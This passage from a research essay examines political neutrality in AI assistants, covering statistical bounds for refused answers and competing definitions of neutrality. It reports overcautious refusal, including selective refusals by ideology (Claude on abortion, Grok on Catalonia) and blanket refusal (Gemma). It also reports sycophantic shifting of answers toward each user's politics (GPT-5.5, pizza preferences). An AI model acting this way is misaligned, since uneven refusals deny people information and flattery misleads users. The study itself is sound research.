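The narrower result depends on monotonicity, which Lee calls fundamentally untestable with this kind of data alone. In the abortion example, the model might have answered four conversations whatever the user's politics and a fifth only for a liberal. Or it might have answered five only for liberals and a different four only for conservatives. The answer rates are the same in both cases, but in the second, no conversation would be answered for both liberals and conservatives, so the comparison has no meaning.

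When the monotonicity assumption is wrong, the Lee bounds can be wrong too. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives a numerical example in which the true effect is zero but the bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) finds that monotonicity fails even in Job Corps if it must hold in the same direction for everyone. Lee's method also lets researchers calculate the trim separately for people with different characteristics. For language models, they could calculate it separately for each topic or type of request.

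### Applying the methods to six assistants

Timoneda treated refusal and position as separate outcomes in the experiment with six assistants. Analysing refusal requires no assumption about missing answers, because a refusal is an observation. On abortion, Claude's refusal rate rose by about 6 percentage points with each step in the user's ideology from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, while Mistral's fell by about 6 points. On Catalan independence, Grok's refusal rate rose by 13 points with each step towards support for independence.

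Even these estimates depend on what the researcher counts as one observation. The three answers in a conversation tend to resemble each other, so they aren't independent. Timoneda repeated the calculations, treating each conversation as one unit. Most conclusions stayed the same, but a small increase in DeepSeek's refusals associated with support for Catalan independence became statistically significant (the p-value fell from 0.069 to 0.006).

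The second outcome, position, is missing whenever a system refuses. Timoneda measured how far each system's answers moved towards the user's side with each of the four steps between the most conservative and most liberal users. The maximum is 3 points per step, which a system would reach if it gave every conservative a 0 and every liberal a 10.

On abortion, GPT-5.5's answers moved by 0.79 points per step, with a worst-case range of 0.32 to 1.08, so it adapted to its users whatever its missing answers would have been. Claude's answers moved by 0.30 points, but its range of −2.55 to 2.59 covered most of the possible values. Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral also had ranges that included zero. Gemma refused every question, so its range was the full −3 to 3.

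Timoneda then calculated Lee bounds for the gap between users at the two extremes, a check that was not in the registered plan. In the table, a positive gap means the answers moved towards the user's side. The trim is the share of answers removed from the group that the system answered more often.

| Topic and system | Trim (%) | Lee bounds | Worst-case range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, GPT-5.5 | 15 | 3.53 to 3.66 | 1.47 to 4.89 |
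| Abortion, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40 | 7.77 to 8.39 | −6.26 to 9.51 |
| Abortion, Grok 4.3 | 42 | 3.32 to 4.61 | −7.67 to 8.58 |
| Abortion, Mistral Small 3.2 | 70 | 1.15 to 2.19 | −7.11 to 8.88 |
| Abortion, Claude Opus 4.8 | 86 | −0.43 to 4.57 | −7.95 to 8.13 |
| Catalonia, GPT-5.5 | 1 | 4.14 to 4.16 | 4.10 to 4.17 |
| Catalonia, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | 8.03 to 8.14 | 2.46 to 8.64 |
| Catalonia, Mistral Small 3.2 | 27 | 4.10 to 4.71 | −7.01 to 8.87 |
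| Catalonia, Grok 4.3 | 91 | −0.93 to 1.43 | −5.09 to 8.84 |

The Lee bounds stay above zero in seven of the nine cases. DeepSeek usually declined the abortion question, but when it answered, its positions for strong liberals and strong conservatives were about 8 points apart. Mistral's result on abortion is less secure because its confidence interval starts at 0.02, just above zero.

The bounds include zero in only two cases, Claude on abortion and Grok on Catalan independence. Both systems answered one side far more often than the other, so trimming left only about seven answers per side in each comparison. The bounds can't show whether these two systems changed their positions to suit the user, but the difference in refusal rates between the two sides is clear without them.

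Timoneda treats the trend in refusals as evidence for monotonicity, but the trend shows only the net change. A system that gained ten answers and lost none when the user became liberal would have the same net change as one that gained thirty and lost twenty, although only the first satisfies monotonicity.

Lee notes that researchers don't need to assume monotonicity if the answer rates for the two groups add up to more than 100 percent, because some conversations must then get an answer whichever group the user belongs to. GPT-5.5 meets this condition on both topics, as does DeepSeek on Catalonia, where it answered 68 percent of strong supporters of independence and 71 percent of strong unionists. In the other six cases, where the systems refused more often, the two rates add up to at most 61 percent, so the conclusion depends on monotonicity, which nobody can test.

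The assumption is also harder to interpret for a language model than for a job seeker. Timoneda's users followed fixed scripts, so whether a conversation got an answer depended partly on random variation in the model's output, not on a person's lasting traits.

The direction of the assumption can also change within a conversation. By GPT-5.5's labels, Grok took a position on abortion with 34 percent of strongly liberal users at the first question. At the last question, it did so with 30 percent of them and 32 percent of strongly conservative users. Grok answered liberals more often over all three questions, so Timoneda trimmed 42 percent of the answers to them. A researcher who looked only at the last question would instead trim about 6 percent of the answers to conservatives.

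### Evidence about the missing answers

Bounds give the range of possible values for the missing answers, but estimating what the model would have answered takes a different kind of data, and each kind available for language models has its own problems. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) suppressed refusals in open models and found skewed preferences in the resulting answers, but those answers may not show what a model would do without that intervention.

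A model's replies before it declines a question can also be informative. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, users summed up their views shortly before asking for the assistant's. Claude's replies to the summaries from strongly conservative users averaged 2.97 on the scale from illegal to legal, where 5 means no lean, and all 50 replies took a side. Its replies to every other group averaged between 4.8 and 5.3. Claude then declined about two thirds of the strongly conservative users' direct questions.

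Despite the low score, Claude partly disagreed with strong conservatives, because every one of those replies argued for exceptions to an abortion ban, such as for rape or ectopic pregnancy. The scoring rules give about 3 to the view that abortion should be illegal with exceptions, even if the user wanted no exceptions. An early version of the rules told the judges to count such disagreement as a lean away from the user's side. In a small pilot, one judge gave such a reply a 6 and the other gave it a 3, and their scores overall had a correlation of −0.17. Timoneda discarded those scores and rewrote the rule.

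Researchers can also repeat a question under different conditions. *Framing the Narrative* compared a model's responses to liberal and conservative users who were otherwise identical, which showed which questions the model answered for both users without assuming monotonicity. Lee could not make this kind of comparison, because the same person can't be observed both with and without access to Job Corps. For Claude Haiku 5.5, 79 percent of the question-and-user combinations had usable answers for both the liberal and the conservative version, compared with 86 percent for Llama 4 Scout. This method still leaves out every question that the model refused for either user.

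Rerunning refused prompts recovers some of the missing answers. Among the answers that Claude Haiku 5.5 gave only after a rerun, the gap between liberal and conservative users was 0.47 points, compared with 0.62 among all its usable answers. The recovered answers therefore also shifted towards the user's politics, but less strongly.

That is the most direct evidence here that a model's missing answers resemble the ones it gives, but it covers only one model and only the refusals that became answers when the prompts were rerun. About 12 percent of Claude Haiku 5.5's prompts still had no usable answer after the reruns. The model had refused prompts about abortion most often, so many of the answers still missing are probably about abortion, where they would matter most.

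## Whether declining to answer counts as neutral

Whether a model is right to decline a question about abortion depends on what "neutral" means, and people who study or regulate AI systems disagree about that. Bounds and repeated questions can't settle it, because they only narrow down what the model might have said. Some people treat declining as the safest way to be neutral, while others call it a failure. Others define neutrality by whether people on both sides approve, or by editorial rules, and some think full neutrality is impossible. These views lead to different conclusions about whether a model should decline to answer "Should abortion be legal?" and sometimes to odd conclusions about "Does pineapple belong on pizza?"

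### Declining as a way to stay neutral

A model that gives nobody its opinion on abortion appears to favour no side, and it can't spread that opinion to its large audience. Officials have worried about such influence mainly when chatbots give voting advice. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested four chatbots. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reports that in more than half of cases they suggested either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the authority warned people not to let chatbots decide their vote. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish analysis that found similar favouritism in ChatGPT and Gemini. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots in the United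 States recommended candidates and got voting facts wrong before the midterms.

On this view, a model is neutral if it responds to everyone with "I can't discuss abortion", or if it summarizes both sides without endorsing either. Declining the pizza question is also neutral, but it protects nobody because the answer wouldn't affect how anyone votes.

The findings about voting advice are a reason not to recommend a party, but they don't justify refusing to explain what each party proposes. It is also unclear how far ordinary answers move voters. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, American voters who discussed a policy issue with a model instructed to argue for one side moved 3.5 percentage points towards its position on average. When models conversed naturally, the researchers detected no effect and could rule out one as large as the minimum they had preregistered as meaningful.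 Months of regular use could still influence voters in ways the experiment would not capture.

Declining may also help one side. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that taking no position implicitly favours whichever side is stronger. Where abortion is illegal, for example, a model that won't discuss it leaves the ban unchallenged.

Someone who defends declining to answer can reply that neutrality depends on how a model treats the two sides, not on which side benefits. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought neutrality of effect impossible. A policy of declining to answer anyone could be neutral in aim even if it helped the stronger side.

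Declining to answer is not neutral if the model declines for some users and answers others, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on abortion in Timoneda's experiment. The pattern was uneven even though each refusal could pass as neutral when read alone.

### Declining as a failure

Someone who asks about abortion may need information more than the model's opinion, and a bare refusal provides neither. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a model whose refusals keep a minority group from learning its rights. Even when a model refuses all groups at the same rate, the refusals harm some people more than others, because a woman with an unwanted pregnancy loses more from "I can't discuss abortion" than a student preparing for a debate does.

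Yadav and colleagues call some political refusals censorship. They recognize that leaving facts out of an answer can also be censorship, but they do not measure such omissions.

Refusing the pizza question is unhelpful too, but the user loses only some light conversation. The harm from a refusal therefore depends on what the user needed, which a refusal rate does not measure.

The best reply to this position is that a model's opinion is not information. If a model sets out the arguments about abortion and states the current law, the user has what they need to decide without the model's own view. This argument defends a non-committal answer but not a bare refusal. It also makes Gemma 4's 100 percent refusal rate on abortion look less serious, since Gemma's first answers were long summaries of both sides.

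### Equal approval from both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define neutrality by how people on opposing sides rate the same response. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two sides' average approval scores. A response is on the Pareto frontier if no other response would raise one side's score without lowering the other's. The neutral response is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

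|*s*₁ − *s*₂|

Under the standard called maximum equal approval, a small gap between the two sides' ratings is not enough to make a response neutral. If both sides rate a refusal at 0.2 and a summary at 0.6, each response has a gap of zero, but only the summary can be neutral because both sides prefer it.

The researchers chose 20 contested American policy issues and took 10 questions on each from Reddit posts, some calmly worded and others highly charged. They collected eight responses to each question. Five were the default responses of different models. They had GPT-5.4 write the other three: one arguing for each side, and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph and closed without endorsing either.

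The 7,434 American participants each stated their position on four issues and read one response per issue, without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with seven statements about each response, which produced 208,152 evaluations. The main statement was "I approve of this AI response", scored from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The last column of the table shows how often each kind of response came closest to maximum equal approval.

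| Response | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Share of issues where it was the most neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
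| GPT-5.4, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

Four of the five default responses were more popular with liberals, and GPT-5.4's had the largest gap. Grok's default looks even on average, but it leaned liberal on issues such as abortion and conservative on others such as deportation. Both sides rated it below the balanced response. On school vouchers and hate speech, most defaults were more popular with conservatives.

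The balanced response had an advantage over the default responses because GPT-5.4 built it from two arguments it had already written. The fairest comparison is with GPT-5.4's own default. Switching from that default to the balanced response raised conservative approval by 0.08 and lowered liberal approval by 0.03.

Stray and colleagues did not test refusals. They call refusing a potentially valid form of neutrality, but note that a refusal can have no slant and still fail to maximize approval. Participants' comments on the answers they saw suggest that some would have disliked a refusal. A language model classified 16 percent of the comments on highly rated default responses as praise for addressing a controversial topic instead of refusing.

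The study tested a non-committal answer, the balanced response, which came out as most neutral. Timoneda would count the same kind of answer as a refusal, so it would raise a model's refusal rate.

Abortion was among the hardest issues. Conservatives approved of the balanced response 26 percent less than they approved of a response that argued their side, while the average drop across all issues was under 10 percent for each side. Stray and colleagues attribute the largest drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. Even so, at least one kind of response to the abortion questions scored above 0.60 with both sides.

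The main weakness of this definition is that people can approve of something false. If many people on one side believed a false claim about the medical risks of abortion, a response that corrected it could count as less neutral. Stray and colleagues chose questions about values partly for this reason. They also expect people to mark down misleading arguments from the other side, but they have not tested this. The definition also requires someone to decide which groups count as sides, and equal approval does not account for differences in power between them.

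The definition works for any two groups, so a researcher could apply it to people who like pineapple on pizza and people who don't, though nobody has reported doing so. A carefully balanced answer might do worse in such a test than a joke.

### Editorial rules for each type of request

Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, judge a response together with the request that prompted it. They work with Forum AI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its team interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals, and turned their standards into a flowchart that first sorts requests by type. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe some of the rules:

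- If the user asks for an argument for one position, writing it is neutral and refusing to engage with that position is a failure.
- If the question contains a false or loaded premise, the model should correct it without overcorrecting.
- If the question asks what should happen, the model should present the sides evenly and not steer the user.
- If the question is open-ended, the model should not use talk of "nuance" to disguise a one-sided answer.

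"Should abortion be legal?" is a question about what should happen, so a summary of both sides passes and a plain "yes" fails. A bare refusal would probably fail too, because it presents neither side, but the published rules don't cover that case directly. If the user instead asks for an essay against legal abortion, a one-sided essay passes, and a summary of both sides would probably fail because the user didn't ask for one.

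NewsBench covers political news, so it has no rule for lifestyle questions such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Its rule for questions about what should happen, applied literally, would require a balanced answer to that question too.

When a response fails the neutrality test, the judge uses a second flowchart to classify it as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither. Selective refusals are one sign of a lean, along with the premises a model accepts and the way it frames an issue. The judge would need to see how the model handled the opposite request to recognize a selective refusal. Wilde and colleagues wrote some prompts to balance politically one-sided ones, but they do not explain how the judge compares them, and they publish no refusal rates.

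Two experts applied the neutrality rules fairly consistently. They labelled about 160 responses independently, and their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an F1 score of 0.86 against the final expert labels. On the direction of lean, the experts' agreement was 0.65, just below the team's minimum of 0.67, and a GPT-5.4 judge scored 0.79.

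In May 2026, Wilde and colleagues ran 3,135 prompts on four models. The lean in the last column covers only failures with a clear direction.

| Model | Responses that passed on neutrality (%) | Lean of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0 | Left, 4.9 to 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2 | Left, 12.7 to 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8 | Left, 15.5 to 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1 | Right, 4.2 to 1 |

A GPT model leaned furthest left in both this study and the approval study. The studies differ on Grok, whose average approval was almost equal on the two sides. The approval study used an earlier version of Grok, so the definitions may not be the only cause of the difference.

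The best objection to editorial rules is that different writers might produce different ones, and Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that an equally qualified panel might have set other standards. Agreement between experts shows that they understood the rules in the same way, but people on either side of the abortion debate might still reject those rules. Forum AI keeps the full flowcharts and test prompts private, so outsiders can't check how it would score a particular refusal.

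### Neutrality as an approximation

Fisher and colleagues think every definition of neutrality will fall short. They argue that there is no neutral midpoint, because a moderate view is also a political position. For example, many people on both sides of the abortion debate would oppose a compromise law that allowed abortion only in the first months of pregnancy. It is also impossible to fully establish what a developer intended or what consequences an answer will have.

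Aldahoul and colleagues point out that political scientists avoid the word "bias" because it presupposes a neutral position that nobody has defined. Comparing models with legislators, judges and voters shows where a model stands politically without treating any of those groups as neutral.

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality and rate each on five qualities. The table shows the five approximations most relevant to refusals. The other three are disclosing bias in a response, disclosing it for a whole system, and having many models with different leanings.

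| Approximation | Example on abortion | Useful | Safe | Clear | Fair | Gives users control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't discuss abortion" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoidance | A related fact instead of an answer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reasonable pluralism | All reasonable views | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uniform neutrality | The same response for every user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
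| Reflective neutrality | The user's own view | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. They rate refusal as fair only if the model refuses both sides. Their sample procedure for choosing among the options ranks partial information and avoidance above outright refusal when a balanced overview isn't feasible.

The researchers also tested four models that are now several generations old. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3 percent of its responses to political opinion questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same in 68.8 percent of its responses about universal human rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer. The habit of presenting several viewpoints can therefore extend to questions that most people consider settled.

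Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that neutrality is both unattainable and undesirable because a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. The point about honesty has some merit on climate change, where an accurate answer contradicts a view more common on the right. But Hagendorff's argument doesn't settle abortion, because one side sees abortion as a serious harm and the other sees a ban as one. GPT-5.4's balanced responses are also evidence that a lean isn't inevitable, since the two sides approved of them almost equally.

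The options for approximating neutrality include opposite behaviours, which is a problem in practice. A developer could defend a model that refuses everyone as using the refusal approach, and one that agrees with everyone as using reflective neutrality. Approximate neutrality constrains developers only if they say in advance which approximation they are using and how others can check it.

### Three models, one question about abortion

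Suppose one model refuses to discuss abortion with anyone, another presents both sides to everyone, and a third agrees with each user. The table shows how each definition classifies all three. Some entries are inferences, because no study has tested every combination.

| Definition | Refuses everyone | Gives both sides | Agrees with each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining is neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Not neutral |
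| Declining is a failure | Fails | Passes if it gives enough information | Answers, but leaves out the other side |
| Equal approval | Probably fails, because approval would be low | Usually does best | Fails, because each answer pleases only one side |
| Editorial rules | Probably fails | Passes | Fails |
| Approximation | Fair but not useful | Fair and useful, but can be long and confusing | Useful but not fair |

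Gemma came closest to the model that refuses everyone, although its place in the table depends on whether its summaries of both sides count as refusals. GPT-5.5 partly resembled the model that agrees with each user. On a scale from illegal (0) to legal (10), its answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones.

The approval definition rules out agreeing with each user only because both sides must rate the same response. If a company instead asked users to rate the answers they had received, a model that argued each user's own side would score about 0.74 with conservatives and 0.75 with liberals, judging by Stray and colleagues' averages. The balanced response scored 0.68 and 0.69. Both approaches would get nearly equal approval from the two sides, but telling people what they wanted to hear would get more of it.

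### Whether a lifestyle question needs a neutrality standard

For most lifestyle questions, declining to answer probably doesn't count as neutral. The main reasons for political neutrality are to avoid influencing votes and to keep the trust of people on both sides, and neither reason applies when a model says it likes pineapple on pizza. Timoneda's registered plan reflects this difference by setting a neutral range of 4 to 6 for answers about abortion but no target for pizza.

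Other standards still apply. All six systems in Timoneda's study adapted to a user's taste in pizza, which may be harmless but is still flattery if the model would have told someone else the opposite. A model that praised one country's food and mocked another's could treat people unfairly without taking a political side. Some questions about taste also involve policy disputes. "Is a vegan diet better?" can be about flavour, health, animal welfare or the climate, and a model may have good reason to give its opinion on flavour but set out several views on the climate.

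A benchmark that mixes political and lifestyle questions should therefore not score non-committal answers the same way on both. If it always rewards them, a model can raise its score by refusing to say whether it likes pineapple, and if it always penalizes them, a model loses points for a summary of the abortion debate that people on both sides might approve of.
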